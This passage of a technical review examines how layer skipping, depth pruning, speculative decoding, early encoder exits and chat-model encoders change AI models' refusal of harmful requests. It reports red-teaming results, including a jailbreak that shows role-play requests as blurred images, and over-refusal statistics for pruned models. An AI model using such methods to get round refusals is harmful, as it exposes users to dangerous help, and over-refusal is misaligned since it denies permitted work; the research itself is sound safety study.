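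Let q(w) be the probability that the draft gives to word w, and p(w) the probability that the full model gives it. Under the exact rule, the software accepts a drafted word w with probability min(1, p(w)/q(w)). If it rejects the word, it discards it and the rest of the draft, then samples one replacement word w with probability proportional to max(0, p(w) − q(w)).

In a simplified example, the answer to a harmful request can open with only two words, one that refuses and one that complies. The draft refuses with probability 0.30 and the full model with probability 0.95.

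- The draft proposes the refusing word 30% of the time. The ratio 0.95/0.30 is above 1, so the software always accepts it. This contributes 0.30.
- The draft proposes the complying word 70% of the time. The software accepts it with probability 0.05/0.70, or about 7%, which lets compliance through 5% of the time overall. It rejects the word in the other 65% of cases.
- For the replacement, the refusing word has a weight of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, and the complying word has a weight of 0, because 0.05 − 0.70 is negative. The replacement is therefore always the refusing word.

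The total chance of a refusal is 0.30 + 0.65 = 0.95, the same as the full model's. The calculation works for any number of candidate words. Each word is accepted from the draft with probability min(p, q) and chosen as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), which add up to p, the full model's probability for that word. Since this holds at every position in the answer, the whole text follows the full model's probabilities. A draft that rarely refuses slows the system down, because the software throws much of it away, but it doesn't make the answers less safe.

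The exact check is simpler when the software always takes the most likely word instead of sampling. The software then keeps a drafted word only if it is also the full model's most likely word.

The guarantee is only that the faster system matches the full-depth model. LayerSkip's extra training changes the model's weights, so the full-depth model might already refuse less than the original model did, and exact checking would reproduce any such drop.

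Some faster variants relax the rule and accept drafted words that are merely plausible under the full model. If the software accepts with probability min(1, 4p/q) in the example above, the complying word gets through 20% of the time and the refusal rate drops to 0.80. If it accepts either of the full model's two most likely words, it accepts every drafted word in this example, and the refusal rate falls to the draft's 0.30. The protection also fails if the checking model exits early or if users see the draft before the check.

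### Skipping layers while keeping the maths

Layer-skipping methods have no such check, and Li and Harris measured how this affects safety. FlexiDepth can skip whole layers in the upper half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while DiffSkip skips only MLP steps. Router-Tuning does similar skipping in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ShortGPT and LaCo permanently cut Llama from 32 layers to 24, ShortGPT by deleting layers and LaCo by merging them. WildGuard, an automatic judge, labelled the models' answers to requests from WildJailbreak and HarmBench. The WildJailbreak requests often use a story or a role, while the HarmBench requests are plainer.

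| Model | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | GSM8K accuracy | WildJailbreak answers stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, full | 8.3% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 70.4% | 0% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 65.7% | 4.2% |
| DiffSkip | 31.3% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 63.3% | 91.7% |
| SafeDepth | 30.2% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 66.6% | 5.2% |
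| ShortGPT, 24 layers | 60.4% | 70.4% | 76.8% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| LaCo, 24 layers | 41.7% | 20.8% | 46.4% | 2.6% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full | 52.1% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 70.7% | 0% |
| Router-Tuning, whole layers | 72.9% | 81.1% | 1.6% | 72.0% | 2.1% |

FlexiDepth kept 93% of Llama's maths accuracy, yet unsafe answers on WildJailbreak rose fivefold. It also refused more harmless prompts, so it got worse at telling the two kinds apart. Router-Tuning is the more alarming case. The model still solved as many maths problems as before, wrote fluently, and went from almost always refusing plain harmful requests to mostly answering them. (It did lose general knowledge: accuracy on the MMLU test fell from 73.6% to 55.5%.)

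Turning all of FlexiDepth's layers back on reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak to 7.6%. Skipping layers therefore caused the damage, and the model's weights still supported refusal. Li and Harris report no such test for Router-Tuning, so training its router may also have contributed to the damage there.

They also restored FlexiDepth's skipped layers for only part of the process. Unsafe answers fell from 41.7% to 9.6% when all layers ran while the model read the prompt, but only to 36.4% when all layers ran while it wrote the answer. We would expect this from the work on late refusal writing, because the pass that reads the prompt also produces the first word of the answer, where refusals begin. However, with the layers restored only for the prompt, the model refused 27.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 7.2% when all layers ran throughout.

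The percentages in this experiment seem to come from samples of different sizes (41.67% fits 40 of 96 prompts, and 9.6% fits 24 of 250), so only large differences between them are meaningful.

Layers 18 and 20 mattered more than the last ones. On what looks like a sample of just 32 prompts, restoring either one alone during reading cut unsafe answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 gave 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 changed nothing. Layers 18 and 20 lie just above the point where Reblitz-Richardson found refusals hard to undo in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

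This model also gave harmful answers to some prompts that its activations marked as harmful. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946, and 62 of 200 harmful prompts scored as dangerous at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer. In a paired test, skipping a single later layer rarely changed the outcome. It turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged.

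SafeDepth aims to teach the router which layers are needed for safe answers. When the model gives an unsafe answer, the training procedure switches individual layers on or off for that prompt, generates the answer again, and rewards the changes that made it safe. The method clearly improves on FlexiDepth, but on WildJailbreak it still produces more than three times as many unsafe answers as the full model.

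SafeDepth doesn't save computation on these prompts either. The full Llama used about 4.0 trillion operations per answer because its refusals are short, compared with 5.3 trillion for SafeDepth and 7.1 trillion for FlexiDepth, which wrote longer answers. On GSM8K, where answers are similar in length, SafeDepth used 30% fewer operations than the full model.

### Deleting layers without repair

Azizi and colleagues found nearly the opposite order when they removed layers from ordinary models as a comparison for their work on loops. They kept a quarter, half or three-quarters of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, presumably the lowest, since they treat the number kept as the readout depth. Even with three-quarters of its layers, the model solved only 0.8% of GSM8K problems, and only 22% of its answers to harmful prompts passed their filter for broken text.

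A probe at that depth still detected harm with an AUC of 0.978. An exit there would keep the recognition, as the work on refusal writing suggested. But it can't show what happens to the refusal, because a model stopped at that depth can hardly write anything.

They then removed fewer layers at a time. The compliance figures below cover only the answers that passed the filter.

| Layers kept | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | GSM8K accuracy | Answers passing the filter |
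|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (full) | 80.3% | 5.3% | 75.0 points | 8.9% | 73.3% | 99.6% |
| 27 | 78.4% | 5.3% | 73.1 points | 9.8% | 63.3% | 98.1% |
| 26 | 67.0% | 0% | 67.0 points | 14.3% | 45.8% | 35.0% |
| 24 | 56.8% | 12.5% | 44.3 points | 27.0% | 5.8% | 14.2% |

With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89.4% of its refusal gap and 62.5% of its maths accuracy, a difference of 26.9 percentage points (95% interval 7.5 to 46.8). Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also kept more of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy after losing one layer. Azizi and colleagues conclude that ordinary models lose refusal last, whereas looped models lose it first.

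The refusal gap understates the effect of cutting two layers. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 13 points, but refusals of harmless ones also fell, to zero, which kept the gap larger than it would otherwise have been. Few operators would deploy this model, since 65% of its answers to harmful prompts were too broken to count.

The conclusion also doesn't hold for layer skipping, where FlexiDepth and Router-Tuning lost refusals but kept their maths. The most likely reason is that both include components trained to keep the model useful while it skips layers, and such training can preserve maths without preserving refusal. Azizi and colleagues deleted layers and did nothing to repair the model, so everything that depends on fluent text broke early. Ouro fits the same explanation, since its pre-training taught it to predict text at every loop, before it had learned to refuse.

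The choice of prompts may also account for some of the difference. FlexiDepth lost far less on the undisguised requests that Azizi and colleagues used here, though Router-Tuning lost nearly everything on them.

Removing a model's upper layers does less damage when the model doesn't have to generate text. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), for example, applies a safety classifier to the activations at layer 22 of Qwen3-4B and removes the 14 layers above that layer.

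### Deleting layers and then retraining

In practice, developers usually follow depth pruning with a short round of fine-tuning, known as healing. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, measured six abilities before pruning, after it and after healing. They used four small chat models with between 1.2 and 1.7 billion parameters: OLMo-2-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. To choose which layers to delete, they computed for each one

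Block Influence = 1 − cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output

and removed those with the lowest scores, which change the hidden state's direction least. Llama and OLMo lost 2 of 16 layers, SmolLM2 lost 4 of 24, and Qwen lost 7 of 28. Most of the deleted layers were in the middle or upper part of the network.

The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Function calling, in which the model writes a correctly formatted request to a software tool, kept at most 5% of its original score, and maths at most 7%. By this comparison, refusal was again among the better-preserved abilities, but it fell sharply in every model.

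For healing, the researchers trained each pruned model on answers written by its unpruned version. One of the six groups of training data mixed harmful prompts with ordinary instructions to teach safety. The amount of safety data greatly affected how often the healed model refused prompts. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, and healing with equal shares of all six groups reproduced this over-cautious behaviour. When an automatic planner divided the training budget based on short trial runs, it allocated nothing to the safety group, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

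The results for SmolLM2 were similar. It refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones with equal shares, and 43% and 8% with a version of the planner.

Dhoka and colleagues score a model by averaging its refusal rate on unsafe prompts with its answer rate on harmless ones. The original Qwen model refuses 97% of unsafe prompts and answers 49% of harmless ones, for a score of 73. The version that the planner healed refuses 50% of unsafe prompts, answers or evades the rest, and answers 94% of harmless ones, for a score of 72. The refusal gap is also similar, at 46 points for the original and 44 for the healed version. An operator therefore needs to see both rates, because neither summary number shows how much the model's behavior changed.

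### Fewer refusals and usable harmful help

A model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to help anyone do harm. In the two-layer cut of Qwen3-1.7B, harmful compliance among readable answers rose from 8.9% to 14.3%, but far fewer answers were readable. Across all 260 harmful prompts, the full model gave 23 readable, harmful replies and the shortened one gave 13.

Automatic judges can't be relied on to distinguish a broken model from a dangerous one. WildGuard labelled 70% of ShortGPT's answers to HarmBench as unsafe, and its responses to 77% of harmless prompts as refusals, although the model could solve almost no maths problems and nearly always got stuck repeating itself. These figures probably reflect a broken model more than a dangerous one. Looping alone doesn't prove that a model is broken, because a model can give a complete answer before it starts repeating itself. DiffSkip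 looped in 95% of its GSM8K answers and still got 63% of them right.

Scoring broken text differently can even reverse a result. Azizi and colleagues removed six of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the model apparently refused every harmful prompt that drew a readable answer and 88.5% of the harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues removed seven layers from the same model and found that it refused at most about half of the unsafe prompts. The two groups probably removed different layers, but they also counted refusals differently. Dhoka and colleagues searched the start of each answer for stock refusal phrases, so meaningless text counted as a failure to refuse. The classifier that Azizi and colleagues used seems to have classified much of that text as refusal.

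Toxicity scores have a similar weakness. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, removed channels within layers instead of whole layers. Under an ordinary pruning method, toxicity in Llama-2-7B-chat peaked at 20% pruning, then fell with further pruning. They suggest that the fall may reflect flatter, less coherent writing.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by asking people whether an answer was informative. Dhoka and colleagues had one of their team check 240 responses, and the phrase search matched that person's judgment on 92% of them. But this confirms only that the search detects refusals. They didn't judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts contained harmful help, so their results show that the models refused less often, but not how much more dangerous the answers became.

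That test matters most for the healed models. Right after pruning, Qwen couldn't write any valid function calls, and many of its answers to prompts it didn't refuse were probably useless. After the planner's healing, it had regained 58% of its score for function calling and 62% for following instructions, but it still refused only half of the unsafe prompts.

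## Vision-language models that take image features from an earlier encoder layer

A vision-language model has two stacks of layers, an image encoder that turns a picture into vectors and a language model that processes those vectors with the user's text and generates the answer. Developers can stop the encoder early and still run every layer of the language model, but the model may then refuse less often, even though the layers that produce refusals still run.

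### How a picture reaches the language model

The open model LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. It cuts a picture into 576 patches and passes them through 24 layers. A small MLP called the projector then converts each patch's vector to the size of a token embedding. The language model, Vicuna-7B, receives the results alongside the text tokens and processes everything through its own 32 layers. Write eₗ for the patch vectors after encoder layer l, P for the projector and x for the text:

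answer = LM(P(eₗ), x)

Users can set l each time they run the model. The *LLaVa* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software library gives the default as −2, the second-to-last layer (23 of 24). The library's *LLaVA-NeXT* page lists the same default for the model's successor, which accepts larger images.

Llama 3.2 11B, by contrast, combines the outputs of several encoder layers. Its encoder has 32 layers followed by 8 added ones, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the developers join the outputs of layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31 to the final output. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that the text tokens draw on the result through additional attention steps at every fourth layer of the language model, so the image features aren't added as extra tokens. The developers froze the language model's own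 weights while they trained these steps.

Vision-language models use earlier encoder layers mainly to keep fine visual detail or to save computation. Deep layers are closer to the meaning of a caption, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* that most developers choose between shallow and deep layers by rule of thumb. *QwenVLConnector* (2026), a medical chatbot, averages layers 1 to 16 and layers 17 to 32 separately and adds both averages to the encoder's normal output. To save computation, Samsung Research's *T-GEMS* adds exits to CLIP, whose standard encoder runs every layer even on simple pictures.

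### Harmful requests with harmless pictures

In *Unfair Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested how refusals change with the encoder layer. They paired each of 10 harmful requests with each of 10 harmless pictures, such as a city skyline and a television, to make 100 prompts. For each prompt, they passed the features from each encoder layer in turn through the usual projector. Their follow-up, *Layer-wise Alignment* (2025), adds LLaVA-NeXT, human raters and a repair.

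The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 on the 100 prompts. Llama Guard is a classifier that labels answers as harmful, Perspective API scores how toxic their wording is, and the reward model predicts how much people would prefer an answer.

| Measure | Early layers (1–8) | Middle layers (9–16) | Late layers (17–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Llama Guard (2024 paper) | 50.0% | 46.6% | 21.4% |
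| Harmful, Llama Guard (2025 paper) | 75.4% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Harmful, human raters | 29.5% | 55.1% | 66.0% |
| Average toxicity | 8.2 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Average reward (higher is better) | 0.57 | −0.34 | −0.52 |

Bachu and colleagues conclude from the Llama Guard figures that early and middle layers are the most dangerous, but the early layers score as the least harmful on the other three measures. The human raters, who didn't know which layer had produced an answer, ranked the late layers last. They agreed closely (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but each rated only 200 answers spread over many settings, so the figure for any one range of layers is rough.

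The disagreement probably arises because early features often produce broken text. Bachu and colleagues acknowledge that answers from early exits are sometimes incomplete or incoherent, and that Llama Guard once labelled a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe. Toxicity scores can also be high for a refusal that repeats the wording of the request. One such full refusal, to a request about sexual harassment, scored 42, while "I'm sorry" alone scored 1.7.

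The two sets of Llama Guard figures also differ by more than 20 points, although the average toxicity is the same in both papers. The answers were therefore probably the same, and the judge or its settings probably changed. The results still support the weaker claim that LLaVA-1.5 gave many harmful answers when its features came from a layer other than the default, including layers not far below it. In one example, it refused a request with its default features but complied with features from layer 22.

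Llama 3.2 was much more robust. Llama Guard labelled an average of 13.7% of its answers harmful for layers 1 to 10, 0.4% for layers 11 to 20 and 1.3% for layers 21 to 32. One of the first ten layers reached 58%, which accounts for over 40% of that group's total. Average toxicity fell only slightly from early to late layers, from 10.3 to 7.4. Bachu and colleagues label the model's default as layer 32, but the released model combines six outputs, so it is harder to tell what switching to a single layer changed.

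Some of the answers counted as harmful would not help anyone do harm. With features from layer 5, Llama 3.2 described a picture of a television as a photograph of someone holding a crack pipe. The model misidentified the picture, and the printed extract of its answer contains no instructions.

### Why the encoder can't be where the safety is

In the *Unfair Alignment* experiment, the encoder receives only the picture, and the harmful request goes straight to the language model as text. For a given photograph, the features at layer 10 are the same whether the user asks for a recipe or bomb-making instructions, so no encoder layer can recognise or refuse the request. The paper's title suggests that safety is spread unevenly over the encoder's layers, and the 2025 abstract refers to an "uneven distribution of harmful information" across them, but neither description can be literally true of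 this experiment.

So the change must happen in the language model, in response to vectors it wasn't trained on. Bachu and colleagues also favour this explanation, suggesting that intermediate features combined with a harmful text produce hidden states outside the region that safety training covered.

Several results from Bachu and colleagues fit this explanation. Accuracy on VQA-v2, which tests ordinary questions about pictures, was about 25% with early features, 47% with middle ones and 74% with late ones, so the projector and language model can barely use the early features. The repair described below restores many refusals by changing only the language model. Llama 3.2, whose normal input includes features from several depths, lost much less safety than LLaVA-1.5. Bachu and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which included pictures for Llama but covered only the language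 model for LLaVA. Llama's language model was also frozen during training on pictures, which may have helped by preserving what it had learned from text.

Poor legibility doesn't fully explain the harmful answers, though. If the human ratings are roughly right, the model gave the most harmful answers with late features, which it could interpret fairly well. The features may only need to be unfamiliar enough to disrupt a refusal but familiar enough for the model to keep writing coherently.

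It is also unclear how much the choice of encoder layer matters. Work cited in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that adding any image can make a language model answer harmful text it would otherwise refuse. Comparing features from earlier layers with random vectors of the same size would show whether those features have an effect that other unfamiliar input doesn't.

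A better test would train a separate model for each encoder layer, with the same safety training. If the models refused equally often, unfamiliarity would explain the effect. If those with early features still refused less, depth itself would matter. Chen and colleagues have already done part of this experiment. They trained LLaVA-style models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on features from different layers and compared their performance on visual tasks.

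Research on the opposite failure, over-refusal, also places refusal in the language model. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) found that instructing models to be safe made them decline harmless questions about pictures that they could otherwise answer. The visual evidence was still available inside the model, and the shift towards refusal appeared in late hidden states. Suppressing the signals related to refusal made the models answer again.

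### Layer-wise PPO

The repair adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In PPO, the model writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Layer-wise PPO applies the same training using image features from one chosen encoder layer instead of the default layer.

For the word yₜ at position t, let ρₜ be its probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer:

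ρₜ = π_new(yₜ | eₗ, x, earlier words) / π_old(yₜ | eₗ, x, earlier words)

Training maximises the average over all words of

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ)

where clip keeps ρₜ within the stated limits. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better things went after this word than the training system expected. If V is the expected future reward at each position and rₜ the reward received there, the surprise at one step is

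δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

and the advantage adds up the surprises from that step onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The constants γ and λ lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose "sorry" has an advantage of 2, ε is 0.2, and training raises the word's probability from 0.20 to 0.30. Then ρ is 1.5, the unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The formula uses the smaller term, so raising the probability above 0.24 brings no further gain. This prevents one batch of answers from changing the model too much. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the original model.

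Bachu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on RedTeam-2K, a set of harmful queries covering 16 kinds of policy violation, updating only a small set of weights added to the language model. They report less harm on all three of their test sets. The table gives the share of harmful answers for two of these sets before and after training: the 100 prompts from the original experiment, and AdvBench-COCO, which pairs harmful requests with everyday photographs.

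| Test set and judge | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, Llama Guard | 75.4% → 45.2% | 70.0% → 47.5% | 48.5% → 21.3% |
| 100 prompts, human raters | 29.5% → 17.5% | 55.1% → 20.0% | 66.0% → 12.7% |
| AdvBench-COCO, human raters | 39.7% → 26.9% | 83.3% → 16.7% | 64.4% → 9.9% |

The improvement is large according to both Llama Guard and the human raters. On the 100 prompts, supervised fine-tuning with the same data reduced Llama Guard's average only from 64.6% to 55.1%, compared with 38.0% for layer-wise PPO. The human raters found the least improvement in early layers. Bachu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which was trained on well-formed answers and is unreliable on broken ones.

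Some of the repaired model's improved responses were not refusals. When the model used layer 15 features and was asked for instructions to make a bomb, it replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. In another case, with layer 17 features, it still began a list of steps.

The repair barely reduced usefulness. Answers to VQA-v2 questions stayed similar, and the average refusal rate on 150 harmless prompts was 4.7% before training and 4.0% after. The repair matters mainly for middle and late layers, because an early exit that gets three-quarters of ordinary questions wrong is still of little use once it is safe.

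Each training run also covers only one encoder layer, whereas random-loop training of looped models covers several depths at once. Bachu and colleagues leave training on all layers at once to future work, because the layers represent pictures differently and a shared solution might protect each layer less well. One run is enough for a developer who always exits at the same layer, but a system that picks the exit for each picture would need either several sets of added weights or a method that nobody has yet tested on this problem.

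### Requests shown as hard-to-read pictures

When the request is in the image, the encoder affects what the language model can recognise. Some systems now turn long documents into images because an image of a page can take fewer tokens than its text. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this can weaken refusals if the image quality is poor.

They rewrote harmful queries as role-play, producing 770 prompts, and showed each as an image at nine resolutions. At the lowest resolution, the models couldn't read the request, so they gave no harmful help. At the highest, they read it and mostly refused. In between, the models could still read most of the text but complied far more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the prompts as plain text, but with 42.9% at the resolution where it complied most, and there it transcribed 92% of the characters correctly.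 GPT-4.1's compliance rose from 12.7% to 32.5%, and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 31.4% to 67.4%.

To see where recognition happens, Song and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of the language model on 120 harmful and 120 harmless texts, then applied the probes unchanged to pictures of text. In shallow layers, the probes classified sharp pictures of harmful requests as harmful, but degraded pictures looked like harmless text and became distinguishable from it only in deeper layers. The depth at which a request becomes recognisable therefore varies within a model, and a probe placed at an early layer because it works on typed text could miss the same request in a blurred image.

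The model may need more layers to recognize a blurred word, or its early layers may already hold the information in a form that a probe trained on text can't read. Training a second set of probes on degraded pictures would distinguish between these explanations, but the practical problem is the same for someone who has only the text-trained probe. Song and colleagues regard the transfer from text to pictures as a strength, since the probes can't have been fitted to pictures. It also means that the probes can detect harm only where a picture's representation resembles that of text.

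Song and colleagues explain the loss of refusal as "cognitive overload", in which deciphering the text leaves the model too little capacity to check its safety. One control partly supports this by ruling out a shortage of tokens as the cause. When they padded the degraded pictures with blank space so that the pictures used about as many tokens as the sharp ones, Qwen3-VL still complied with 69.4% of requests, compared with 35.1% for sharp pictures. But they don't measure any limited resource that reading and checking compete for. Late recognition alone could explain the results, because it leaves fewer layers in which to turn the harm signal into a refusal.

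They also argue that these pictures are familiar to the model, unlike the features in the encoder experiment, because their hidden states overlap with those of sharper pictures on a two-dimensional map. Such a map discards nearly all the dimensions, so the overlap is weak evidence. The role-play also matters, since without it Qwen3-VL complied with 11.7% of the degraded requests, 3.1% of the sharp ones and none of the typed ones.

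Their defence is a prompt that tells the model to transcribe the picture, judge whether the text is harmful, and only then respond. It cut compliance in Qwen3-VL from 67.4% to about 4% and caused no wrongful refusals on 300 harmless documents, though it roughly doubled the length of the output. This fits the account of delayed recognition, since a transcript gives the early layers ordinary text. But the prompt also explicitly asks for a safety check, and Song and colleagues don't separate the effect of that request from the effect of the transcript.

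### Clear pictures that models see and still misjudge

A picture doesn't delay a safety judgement if its content is clear. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in one word or one small part of a picture. For example, a user may ask about standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge, or about crossing the road at a green or a red light. The models had to answer whether the text and picture together were safe.

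The researchers copied the final token's hidden state from the safe input into the run on the unsafe one, a layer at a time, and looked for the first layer where this restored more than half of the safe verdict. If P is the probability of the answer "safe", the restored share is

(P after copying − P unsafe) / (P safe − P unsafe)

If the probability is 0.9 for the safe input and 0.1 for the unsafe one, a copy that raises the unsafe input's probability to 0.7 restores 0.6 of the 0.8 gap, or 75%.

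| Model | Language-model layers | Layer for a changed word | Layer for a changed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

The verdict reached the final token at almost the same layer for both kinds of evidence. This suggests that the delay Song and colleagues found comes from poor legibility rather than from the use of a picture, which agrees with their result for sharp images. However, they measured when a probe can detect harm, whereas this study measured when a requested yes-or-no verdict reaches the token that produces the answer.

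The three models judged 78 unsafe pictures to be safe, but in 61 of those cases they correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red. In most of these cases, the hazard was present in the image tokens, but the states of the text tokens after them moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as in pairs the models judged correctly. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues strengthened the attention from this text to the image tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe", and the models then caught 32 of 59 missed hazards. Reading a deeper layer at the final token wouldn't have worked as well, because a linear probe there mostly reproduced the models' verdicts, including their mistakes.

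## Image generators that use a chat model's hidden states

Many recent text-to-image generators use a chat model to interpret the prompt. They take its hidden states and never have it write a reply, so it can't refuse a harmful request in words, however well its developers trained it to do so.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, often over about 50 steps, until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and these vectors guide every step. In the newest designs, a transformer removes the noise, and within it the token vectors and the vectors for patches of the picture attend to each other.

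Black Forest Labs used CLIP and T5-XXL as text encoders in its first FLUX generators. Neither is a chat model, so neither had been trained to refuse requests. The successor uses a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral, which the company credits with adding world knowledge and an understanding of context (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX.2*, 2025). The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives different reasons for choosing Qwen2.5-VL. Its representations of text and images were already aligned, and it accepts images as input, which image editing needs.

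The layers each generator reads are documented. Hugging Face's *Flux2*, the manual for a widely used software version, lists them for the FLUX.2 models as defaults that users can change.

| Generator | Chat model | Layers read | Total layers | Depth of the highest layer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | Qwen3-4B | 9, 18 and 27 | 36 | 75% |
| FLUX.2 dev | Mistral-3, 24B | 10, 20 and 30 | probably 40 | probably 75% |
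| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 28 (the last) | 28 | 100% |

The Mistral total is inferred from Mistral's other models of that size and generation, because neither Black Forest Labs nor Hugging Face gives a total for this encoder.

Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ImageTTS*, who adapted klein to produce speech, describe how it combines its three layers. For each token, it joins the three states end to end:

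c = [h₉, h₁₈, h₂₇]

Each state has 2,560 numbers, so c has 7,680. A learned matrix reduces these to the 3,072 that the image transformer uses. In both klein and Qwen-Image, the chat model's weights stayed frozen while the generator was trained, so they still reflect whatever safety training the chat model had.

### What the generator can inherit

Klein never uses anything that Qwen3 computes above layer 27, so an operator could delete the top nine layers, or retrain only those layers for safety, and get exactly the same pictures. This follows from the design, but nobody has tested it on harmful prompts. Those nine layers are the top quarter of Qwen3, and in the median chat model most refusal writing took place in the top quarter.

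A refusal signal could still exist at layer 27 or below, and Qwen-Image's generator receives the updates from every layer. But a generator can respond to such a signal only in ways it learned from pictures and captions. If its developers removed most harmful material from the training data, the signal would rarely have appeared in training, and the generator would have had little chance to learn a response. The signal might then do nothing, or it might distort the picture, as unfamiliar encoder features disrupted LLaVA's answers.

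### Which tokens matter to the generator

Researchers usually measure refusal at the last template token before the answer, so it matters whether the image generator receives and uses that token's hidden state. Qwen-Image wraps each prompt in a chat template with a system message that asks for a detailed description of the image. It then discards the hidden states for everything before the prompt and keeps those for the prompt and the five template tokens after it, which end the user's turn and open the assistant's. The generator therefore receives the state at the position where researchers usually measure refusal.

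Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how image tokens divide their attention in Qwen-Image. With short prompts averaging eight tokens, the five template tokens received 76% of the attention to text. With prompts ten times as long, they received 29%, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

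Swapping the template tokens' states between prompts shows that they carry little of the meaning. When the researchers combined the states of one prompt's words with the template states from another prompt, the picture still showed what the words described. They also averaged the template states over 100 prompts and used that average for 40 new prompts. The resulting pictures had a median similarity of 0.99 to the normal ones, where 1 is a perfect match. In a few cases the average changed the object or the number of objects, but making the generator follow the prompt more strongly mostly corrected this.

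The attention has a different explanation. In the first block of the image transformer, the picture's tokens take in the prompt's content. In the second, the template positions copy that content from the picture's tokens, and later blocks use these positions as a store. The information stored there comes mostly from the generator and very little from the chat model.

If Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states at the template tokens encode a refusal, it probably has little effect on the picture. This is an inference from the swap experiment by Li, Li and colleagues, which used ordinary prompts such as requests for an apple or two ovens. A refusal signal could be much larger than the difference between two harmless prompts' template states. Repeating the swap with harmful prompts would test this.

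FLUX.2 dev keeps its entire template, and on short prompts 92% of the attention to text goes to the 33 template tokens. All but one of these come before the user's prompt. Each token in the Mistral model attends only to earlier tokens, so the states of those 32 tokens are the same whatever the user asks and can't contain any information about whether the request is harmful.

FLUX.2's template has a system message and a user's turn but no assistant's turn, where a refusal would usually appear. It does keep the marker that closes the user's instruction. In Mistral's chat format, the answer begins straight after that marker, with no need for another to open the assistant's turn. The generator may therefore receive an early form of the refusal signal at this one token, from layers 10, 20 and 30.

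### Information about harm without a refusal

A generator can draw harmful content only if it receives some information about it. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, tested whether changing that information makes the pictures safer. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ in one sensitive detail, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse in the same place. As in the refusal-direction experiments, they averaged the difference between the two groups' hidden states, here at the encoder's last layer. They then added the resulting safety direction to every token's state.

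They multiplied the direction by 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and by 5 for the other generators. The table shows the share of pictures generated from 4,703 prompts in the I2P benchmark that at least one of two automatic detectors marked as unsafe.

| Generator | Encoder they changed | No change | Safety direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | T5-XXL | 30.7% | 8.5% | 28.1% |
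| FLUX.1 dev | T5-XXL | 28.6% | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 38.4% | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3 | 30.4% | 9.1% | 17.1% |

In the two generators with chat-model encoders, a random direction produced more than half of the improvement, so much of it came simply from disturbing the states. The random direction also did more damage. In Qwen-Image, it lowered a score for how well pictures match their captions from 0.332 to 0.279, while the safety direction lowered it only to 0.318, so the safety direction picks out something more specific.

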